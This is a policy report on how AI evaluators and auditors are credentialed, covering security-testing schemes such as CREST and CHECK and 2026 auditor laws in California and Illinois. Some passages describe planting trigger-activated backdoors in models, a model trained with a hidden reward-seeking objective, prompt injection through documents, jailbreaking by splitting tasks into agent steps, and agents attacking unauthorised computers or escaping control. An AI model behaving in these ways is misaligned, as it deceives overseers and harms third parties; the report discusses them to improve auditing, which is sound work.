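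- The field moves quickly, so an exam on today's systems may soon be out of date. An exam general enough to last may not mean much.
- Someone with a general credential may wrongly believe that it equips them for a specialised field such as finance, and pass a system that is dangerous there.

The second doubt affects any attempt to measure whether credentials work. If the best evaluators stay away, credential holders could do worse than non-holders even if the course improved everyone who took it, so comparing the two groups would make the credential look less effective than it is.

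Interviewees disagreed on who should do the certifying, and many proposed their own organisations. They generally wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to back the certification. Two suggested that regulators could act against certified people or firms that broke professional norms, which would provide some of the disciplinary power that current credentials lack.

Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, for example one for technical testing and another for legal assessment. Privacy certification is somewhat similar, in that a privacy professional can begin with a general certificate and add a specialised one in health care. Separate tracks would let an issuer replace the part on frontier models without rewriting the part on law.

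The interviewees also criticised certificates for organisations. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". More precise rules have problems too. New York City requires employers' automated hiring tools to undergo a bias audit using a particular measure. A tool could treat every group equally and still be bad at choosing people, and one interviewee objected that the audit takes no account of accuracy.

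Fifteen interviews can show what worries people in a field, but not how common each worry is. Several interviewees also had commercial interests, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that those interviewees' incentives may have been misaligned.

### Credentialed people inside accredited firms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of certificate. It calls for outside auditors to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, with deep access to non-public information. Individuals would first qualify at a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialisms such as capability evaluation, alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity.

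Firms would earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and their quality management systems. A government could require an accredited firm when it buys AI services. Accrediting firms would address part of the problem that practitioners raised with Groves and colleagues, because an accreditor could check that a firm has enough specialists and the right mix of them. In security testing, the industry body CREST already combines exams for individual testers with accreditation for firms.

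People without credentials could still take part in limited roles such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues want the field to be able to train new people, and they are particularly keen to recruit academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. This is a practical way to include experts who won't sit an exam. An outstanding researcher could examine a model's internal workings while a credentialed colleague took responsibility for the audit. But people whom no examiner has assessed might then do some of the most difficult work, so a buyer would depend on the firm to supervise them.

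Brundage and colleagues propose supplementing credentials with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors. Such a body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the second auditor found a serious flaw that the first had missed, the regulator would have evidence about the quality of the first auditor's work that an exam could not provide.

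Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors, whoever they are, should treat the company as the main subject of the audit. An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer usually has many models, including internal research versions and special versions for particular customers, so an auditor may examine a safe public product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Even a single model can become more dangerous when the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter, so the system in use may no longer be the one the auditor tested. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might help with the same task as part of an agent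 that breaks it into small steps. The developer may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, on a poorly guarded system. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public service's safeguards.

A skilled red-teamer could miss all four of these problems while doing faultless work on the model provided. To catch them, an audit team has to know which models the company has, what it uses its computing hardware for, and who makes decisions about safety. That requires interviews and internal records as well as tests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for how far an audit has gone. The lowest takes a few weeks and covers one system, mainly through an API. The next takes months, covers more of the company's practices, and adds deeper access to the system and interviews with staff. They think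 no one can yet achieve the top two levels, which aim to rule out deliberate deception by the company.

Several members of the group work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. But their argument about abstraction errors doesn't depend on who makes it. It also applies to the certificates described earlier, many of which cover a developer's commercial products but not the rest of the company.

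### Testing a credential with planted flaws

An experiment could show whether a credential predicts skill. The organisers would plant a flaw in a model, for example by training it to reveal customers' data whenever a request contains a certain phrase. They would give copies to evaluators with and without the credential, allow everyone the same time, tools and access, and count how many in each group found the flaw. They would plant the flaw because, with an ordinary model, nobody knows how many flaws the evaluators have missed.

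They should also hand out some copies without the planted flaw. Otherwise, an evaluator who reported every odd result as a fault would appear highly skilled. The people marking the reports shouldn't know who holds the credential.

The trial has to be fairly large. Suppose that 50 per cent of uncredentialed evaluators would find the flaw, compared with 65 per cent of credentialed ones. The organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size (the trial's power). They also want no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there isn't one (its significance level). The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

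n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary from person to person by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the organisers hope to detect. This gives 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 166.4, so each group needs 167 people. If everyone spent three days on the model, the trial would use about 1,000 working days of skilled labour.

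The size of the difference matters a great deal, as the same formula shows when the uncredentialed group stays at 50 per cent.

| Credentialed evaluators who find the flaw | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 65% | 167 |
| 80% | 36 |

The organisers would need fewer people if they planted several flaws. If each person looked for ten, 17 people per group would be enough in theory, but only if people who found one flaw were no more likely than others to find the next. In practice, good testers will tend to find more of the flaws. If the correlation between one person's results on different flaws is 0.2, the required number of attempts rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and each group needs about 47 people. That looks feasible for a large issuer, though looking for ten flaws would take longer than looking for one.

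A buyer could use a clear result to decide whether to prefer credentialed evaluators for finding that sort of flaw. It wouldn't show that the credential had made them better, since they may have been better before they enrolled. To check whether the course improves people's performance, the issuer could randomly assign applicants to start now or in a year, then test both groups before the second one begins. It could also test people who had failed the exam. If they found as many flaws as those who passed, the exam would be measuring the wrong thing.

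The nearest existing experiment is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated system that rates answers during training, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model through an API, did not.

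This suggests that access matters a good deal, but four teams and one model can't establish how much. If access made no difference and one of four equally able teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The fourth team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The game didn't compare people with and without credentials, so it offers no direct evidence on whether a certificate would have helped.

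A trial in which evaluators look for deliberately planted flaws could separate the effect of credentials from the effect of access by varying both. Half of the credentialed evaluators would get the model's weights and training data and half would get only an API, with the same split among the uncredentialed. The most informative comparison would be between credentialed evaluators with only an API and uncredentialed evaluators with full access. If the second group found more flaws, a buyer would learn more from asking what access the developer had given its testers than from asking which exams they had passed.

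## Security testing: examining the tester and accrediting the firm

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. This work is the closest working precedent for AI red-teaming. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) describes a penetration test as an attempt to falsify the hypothesis that a system is secure. A tester who gets in has therefore shown that the system is insecure. If a tester finds nothing, the system may be secure or the tester may be bad at the job, and most clients can't tell which.

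Britain has certificates for both security testers and their employers. CREST, a non-profit industry body about twenty years old, examines individuals and accredits firms. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a stricter scheme called CHECK, mainly for government systems.

### What CREST asks of firms and testers

Before accrediting a firm, CREST audits its quality processes, data handling and technical methods. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2023) adds continuing duties for members, who must carry suitable insurance, vet their staff, protect clients' information and have a complaints procedure. They must also write down the scope of each test, including anything the client has excluded. If a client overrules a firm's advice in a way that could cause danger or loss, the firm must explain the likely consequences in writing.

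Firms resubmit their policies every year, and CREST reserves the right to reassess them fully every three years, according to CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process*.

CREST offers individuals the Registered Penetration Tester examination and separate certificates for testers of infrastructure and web applications. CREST says on its page about CHECK that passing one of these exams "merely demonstrates technical competence".

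A firm can become accredited without employing anyone who has a CREST qualification, according to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*. CREST considers the staff's skills, experience and any other qualifications instead. But members must tell clients which qualifications the testers on a job hold, so a client can insist on testers who have passed exams.

Members can also take on work outside CREST's rules if they make this clear in the contract or tender. The code of conduct doesn't cover that work, so a buyer who has seen the CREST logo on a firm's website still needs to read the contract. CREST "does not underwrite the result" even when the work is done under its rules.

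### CHECK puts a named person in charge

CHECK ties the firm's status to its people much more tightly. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every test to have a named, accountable leader. The leader is responsible for the team's behaviour and advice, makes sure the team follows NCSC's method, and signs off the report.

Team leaders must be permanent employees of the firm, with security clearance and a satisfactory record with customers. They also need a security testing title at Principal level or above from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that the British government wants AI assurance to learn from. Everyone else on the team needs clearance and at least a Practitioner title.

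To join CHECK, a firm needs at least one qualified leader and two recent test reports by a proposed leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, an examination body. This probably gives leaders some power inside a small firm, because the firm could no longer staff a CHECK test if its only leader resigned. It also gives firms a strong commercial reason to get their staff qualified.

In November 2024, NCSC replaced approved examinations with the council's titles as the qualification for these roles. Examinations still count towards a title, but assessors also consider professionalism, ethical conduct and continued learning, according to *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* by Pen Test Partners, a CHECK member. Team members had until March 2026 to get their titles, according to the firm's 2025 guide for buyers.

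Other CHECK rules deal with problems that no examination can solve. The firm and customer must agree a realistic amount of time for the test. If the customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable the system is, perhaps because it comes at the wrong stage of a project, the firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. The customer can still go ahead, but the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The report must also list any restrictions the customer imposed.

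A similar rule would help AI red-teamers who get too little time or an outdated model. The developer could still refuse more time or access, but readers of the report would know it had refused.

NCSC also reviews finished work. According to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), firms must send NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and it samples them at random through the year to check that members still meet the standard. A reviewer can tell from a report whether the tester explained a flaw clearly and gave sensible advice, but flaws the tester missed are much harder to spot because they aren't in the report.

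NCSC warns buyers that it has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as the systems that run industrial equipment, and tells them to check firms' claims themselves. Buyers of AI testing have had much the same problem.

### The two AI accreditations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, CREST launched an accreditation for firms that use AI in their penetration tests. Simpson (2026), writing on CREST's website, says the accreditation is based on two additions to CREST's standards. Domain 7 covers how a firm governs its use of AI, and Annex B covers AI in penetration testing specifically.

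Kucinic, in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, gives a fuller account. He is a vice-president at Packetlabs, one of the first firms to get the accreditation, so he has an interest in making it look demanding. Domain 7 is a baseline requirement for accredited firms, he says, while Annex B is optional. A firm that adopts the annex has to show six things:

- Its written method explains where it uses AI and keeps qualified testers responsible for the outcome.
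- AI stays within the targets that the client has authorised.
- The firm protects client data that passes through AI tools.
- It controls attack material that AI generates, so that nothing unsafe reaches a client's live systems.
- Qualified testers validate the findings and decide how serious they are.
- An expert reviews AI-assisted reports before the client receives them.

The annex excludes fully autonomous attacks by AI. Keeping to authorised targets matters because an AI agent that strays could attack a stranger's computer, as Anthropic's models did in misconfigured tests in 2026. None of the six requirements measures whether a firm finds more flaws with AI than without it.

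No firm held the accreditation at launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told the magazine he expected the first accreditation within a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) later named ten accredited firms: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass.

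In August, CREST opened a separate accreditation, Security Testing of AI, for firms that test clients' AI systems. This accreditation is closer to AI red-teaming. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, quality controls, tools and ways of evaluating AI-specific risks. The firm must also produce enough evidence to support its conclusions. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

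The accreditation covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory, tools and connections to other software. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document it reads to make the model misuse a tool it controls, and a tester who examined only the model could miss this. But the accreditation is about security, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an accredited firm can also judge whether a model has a hidden goal or could help someone make a biological weapon.

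CREST looks at the competence of practitioners, as IoT Insider reports, but does so while assessing the firm. Neither its announcement of the July accreditation nor these accounts of the August one mentions a new examination for individuals. At the August launch, Sentrium Security, a British firm, said it intended to apply.

### The leaked examination notes

In August 2020, somebody posted hundreds of files on GitHub and Dropbox. Some concerned CREST's examinations for infrastructure and web application testers, and many appeared to come from NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, citing The Register, reported that one file contained an offer of a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", with instructions to speak to a line manager to book it.

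CREST first said that the leak did not affect the integrity of its current examinations. It then suspended both examinations for up to a month while it reviewed their contents, according to The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020). It also appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence.

The inquiry took a year. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that 25 of roughly 400 files contained material of concern. CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and someone else had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer.

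Muncaster says NCC Group employees posted the files, but PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) says nobody established who did.

NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and said it had already improved its processes. It stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches, that the breaches continued after 2014, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

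CREST found no anomalies suggesting that candidates had gained an unfair advantage, but this finding is weaker than it sounds, because a competent tester who had seen the notes might have produced an ordinary-looking pass. The breaches were also at least six years old when the inquiry began. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) explains that CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, so outsiders can't check how he reached his conclusions. CREST said the report contained information people had given in confidence.

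Practical examinations may be especially vulnerable to this kind of leak. An issuer that has spent months building a simulated network will want to reuse it, and every candidate learns something about its layout. The new AI hacking examinations have the same weakness.

### What outsiders can learn about a bad firm

NCC Group remained a member because its conduct did not meet CREST's threshold for expulsion, but CREST imposed new security and process requirements. CREST's president, Ian Glover, said a panel of NCC Group's industry peers from CREST's elected executive made the recommendations. CREST's British chair, who was also a director at NCC Group, had recused himself. Glover called the response "entirely proportionate" and pointed out that members of every size pay the same fee, which he said helped to avoid conflicts of interest.

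Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, firms and certification bodies to account.

This sanction against an accredited firm concerned examinations rather than the quality of its testing. Poor testing is harder for outsiders to discover. When CREST investigates a complaint, it undertakes not to give third parties any information the investigation reveals. The firm has to agree to the process, and the complainant receives a summary of the agreed recommendations. CREST may tell other parties if it suspends or expels a firm. NCSC also shares the results of its report sampling only with the firm.

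A buyer therefore can't distinguish a firm that has never had a complaint from one that has settled five in private. The 2023 code bars members from publishing articles derogatory to CREST or to "the dignity of the industry", which is likely to discourage one firm from warning the public about another. Members must, however, report suspected breaches to CREST.

Some secrecy is necessary, because an attacker could use a penetration test report to get into the client's systems. But CREST could publish the number of complaints it has upheld against each firm without revealing anything about the clients.

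### Whether certified testers find more

Although CREST has existed for about twenty years, it is hard to find any public measurement of whether certified testers or accredited firms find more flaws than others. *LLMs as Hackers* noted in 2023 that there was little empirical research even on how penetration testers work.

Evidence suggests that testers vary a great deal. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), security professionals who tested the same target found 49 confirmed flaws between them, but individuals found between 3 and 13. Most participants found the same two flaws, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The time participants spent actively typing did not correlate with success.

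Even the participant who found the most flaws reported only 27 per cent of those the group found, and the group may have missed others. Yet every participant found at least one critical flaw that gave system-level or administrator access. An examination that tested only whether candidates could break in might have passed them all, although the number of flaws they found varied fourfold.

Some of this variation may come from differences in testers' experience. Testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) described looking for flaws they had seen and exploited before, or for mistakes they used to make as programmers. Two equally skilled testers with different careers could therefore find different flaws. CHECK allows for this by requiring each team to have a suitable mix of expertise for the system being tested.

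A buyer might therefore gain more from a second tester than from a certificate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an uncertified tester has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw and a certified one has 25 per cent. Two uncertified testers working independently would have a 36 per cent chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). They would cost about twice as much, and the advantage would shrink if they had similar backgrounds and tended to miss the same things.

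NCSC is well placed to find out what its credentials predict. It could pay a second CHECK firm to repeat a sample of tests without seeing the original findings. Counting the flaws in the large store of reports it already has would be misleading, since senior testers may get the systems that are hardest to break.

The overlap would give a rough estimate of what each firm had missed. If one firm found 12 flaws, the other found 10, and 4 were the same, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30, so the firms would have found 40 and 33 per cent. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both firms will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher and both firms' shares lower. Over enough pairs of tests, NCSC could still see whether teams whose leaders had higher titles missed less.

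## AI auditors in law: California, Illinois and Europe

None of the AI credentials described so far is a legal requirement. In 2026, two American states passed laws about AI auditors, the people and firms that check a developer's claims, controls or legal compliance. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will give some auditors an official designation and stop unregistered ones from selling certain audits, but it won't require anyone to hire an auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license the auditors of the very largest developers.

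Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step beyond rules that have developers assess and disclose their own risks. Anyone relying on an audit also has to trust the auditor, and the four schemes differ in who judges the auditor's competence.

| | Who judges the auditor, and when | Must developers hire one? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | A state agency, before designating it | No |
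| AB 1405 (California) | The same agency, usually after a complaint | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer, when hiring it | Yes, if large, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A federal official, before licensing it | Yes, if very large |

### A designation that nobody has to use

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. Individuals, companies, partnerships, universities and non-profits can apply for designation, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designation means the state's Government Operations Agency accepts that the holder has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods for doing so.

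The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether applicants can assess risks, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also consider whether they employ or engage "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", but the law lets the agency decide what is sufficient. The agency could ask for examinations like those of ISACA or OffSec, years of experience, or a practical trial in which applicants look for planted flaws.

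Applicants must submit their qualifications together with the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will therefore judge people and methods together, whereas the British government treated judging each as a separate option.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Missing a serious flaw isn't on the list, though it might count as conduct that calls the holder's competence into question.

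Holders will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, methods and any changes in governance or funding. They don't have to report how many flaws they found, or whether systems they assessed later caused harm. Unless the agency asks for more, these reports won't show whether designated auditors do better work than others.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. Developers have one incentive to use it: an audit could matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite a favourable audit as evidence that it had taken care, but the injured person could use an unfavourable one to show that the developer knew about a problem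 and released the system anyway.

McNerney's bill was more ambitious in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the bill as it stood then, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two levels of standards for AI systems. A system would have met the lower level by complying with state law and the higher level by going well beyond it. Independent verification organisations would have specialised in the higher level.

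The legislature removed the commission and both levels. The agency now sets criteria for auditors, and working groups help it identify standards, but nobody has to decide how safe an audited system should be. Two designated auditors could therefore hold the same model to different thresholds, just as two developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can accept different amounts of risk.

### California's register records claims

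Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time, and it is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A red-teamer hired by a developer to look for dangerous capabilities would probably not need to register, unless the test was part of checking legal compliance.

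Registration doesn't test competence. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of its services in up to 500 words
- its operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

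The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The law sets no examination or minimum qualification, so an auditor with no certificates can register without listing any. It also doesn't require the agency to check the auditor's claims first.

Registered auditors must assign people who collectively have the knowledge and skills to do the audit, including any specialised expertise. This fits the findings of Groves and colleagues, who heard more support from practitioners for teams of specialists than for individual generalists. But the firm picks its own team, and the agency would probably learn of a bad choice only if somebody complained.

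The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor who has broken the law, after giving the auditor a chance to contest the decision or correct the violation. Removal would end the auditor's right to sell covered audits, whereas someone who loses an ISACA or OffSec certificate can keep working. The agency must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, but it doesn't have to publish them. Buyers may therefore know as little about past complaints against auditors as they do about those against CREST's members.

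Each audit report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also disclose what the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in access, much as a CHECK report lists the customer's restrictions. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. The "AI auditor" can be a corporation, so the firm could presumably sign without any individual vouching for the findings. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company but doesn't require its release to the public.

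A registered auditor with a California accountancy licence satisfies the rules on independence and report content by following the accounting profession's own standards, provided the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

The rule on team competence is one of those that accountants can satisfy in this way. Their professional standards include a general duty of competence, but an accountancy licence is weak evidence that someone can judge a test of a frontier model. It is better evidence that the auditor can be held accountable, because a board already regulates accountants, and an accountant who did a careless AI audit could risk losing a licence needed for other work.

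AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit also became weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting employment with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends, which is a reason to avoid displeasing the developer during it.

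The longer bar would have made auditors harder to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit a developer, and some would refuse the work if it closed off a year of jobs. A 12-month rule still applies in the other direction, so a firm can't assign anyone who worked for the audited company in the previous year with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The earlier rule covered anyone the company had employed in that period.

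### Illinois wants names and a signature

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large AI developers. Illinois added a requirement for a yearly outside audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year.

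These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this broadly means the risk that a model contributes, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. From 2028, an outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied.

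The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, including their use inside the company. This avoids a weakness of management-system certificates, which can let a developer limit the audit to its chatbot and leave out the models it uses internally.

But developers set their own risk thresholds, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. If a developer materially relaxed a threshold shortly before a launch, Illinois would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor would still have no clear ground for a finding against the developer merely because the new threshold was too lenient.

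SB 315 connects the audit of the organisation to specific people at both the developer and the auditor. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has designated senior staff to implement them, with enough power to do so. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest among them. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

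For example, a developer might give its head of safety written authority to stop a release, but an auditor might find that the chief executive overruled her both times she objected to a release last year. The auditor could report that the developer had designated someone but hadn't empowered her. A lead auditor who signed without asking about those releases would be easy to identify if one of the models later caused harm.

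The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but these would not usually cover auditors' names. Over several years, a developer or regulator could see from these reports who had led which audits.

The lead auditor doesn't need a licence, though. By contrast, a CHECK team leader, who also signs the report, must hold a professional title from an outside body. In Illinois, the audit firm must have demonstrated competence, including "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in frontier safety. A firm whose lead auditor knows little about AI might meet that test by hiring good specialists, while an excellent evaluator who has always worked alone might not.

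Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. California's laws and the federal bill also let the audited company pay, an arrangement with a much longer history in financial auditing. The Illinois attorney general enforces the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

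Auditors will have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require them to read it on site and restrict their note-taking. This makes a leak less likely, though it also makes it harder for auditors to compare a safety assessment with logs they saw the week before.

Illinois officials could eventually learn whether some auditors predict safety better than others, but it will be difficult. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, which will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029, so only state officials will be able to match incidents to audits. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It would often exclude a case in which a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, if nobody was hurt.

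There will also be few audits to compare. In an invented example, six developers each have five annual audits. Auditors with a particular credential lead 15 of the 30, and serious incidents follow two of those 15 and five of the other 15. Even if the credential made no difference, a gap at least this large in its holders' favour would occur by chance about one time in five.

### The European comparison

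Illinois's focus on senior staff resembles Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice, under which developers assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. Illinois will also have an outsider judge whether the staff with equivalent responsibility have real authority.

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York transparency laws, under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. The EU's separate quality management duty also concerns the provider's own processes. Neither that duty nor Commitment 8 creates a licence or register for AI auditors. A firm could therefore need to register in California to do work that requires no credential under these European provisions.

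### A licence that depends on how models turn out

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one. These auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, so their main risk would be losing their licence.

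In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require two separate checks. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess continually whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

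The yearly auditor would need demonstrated competence but no licence, much as in Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require more of licence applicants, who would have to provide a plan setting out their methods, how they will keep those methods up to date, and the technical qualifications of their assessors. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on issuing and revoking licences.

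Unlike the state laws, the bill also sets an outside test of acceptable risk. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 a year, an expected annual loss of $100 million, but fails if the chance is one in 100, which raises the expected loss to $10 billion. Auditors have little past experience to base such estimates on, so two competent auditors could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of 100.

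The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the test, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors a strong reason to look hard for problems and report them in writing. It could also lead them to report every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, leaving the developer to work out which ones matter. Because catastrophic failures are rare, a poor auditor might keep its licence for years before anything exposed its poor work.

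The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and Rep. Lori Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. California's register might survive, since it mostly regulates auditors. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and MLex (2026) reported that it hadn't advanced.

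### The auditor in the White House accord

That month, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Each company agreed to four layers of checks, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The first is a set of technical controls, and the second is an internal team that makes sure they work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

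The accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The audited companies will themselves meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The clause on outside auditors, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires independence but sets no qualifications. The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

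In November, Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the accord had a "giant loophole", and asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The firm would benefit if developers had to use accredited auditors, but the accord does leave her question unanswered.

### Whether the laws came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that whether auditors are independent professionals, bound by standards and holding certificates to show their expertise, may matter more than whether they are outsiders. They wanted auditors to face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and to owe clients a duty of confidentiality. They called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent"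 and said there were too few standards, and too few resources for complex audits.

Another trade group, BSA, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own system.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both California bills, agreed that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, but argued that the bills would create them. Anthropic made a related argument in 2024, saying that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like was to prototype one and gather evidence. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted governments to require independent evaluation, publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Anthropic and OpenAI backed both California laws and the Illinois one, although OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements.

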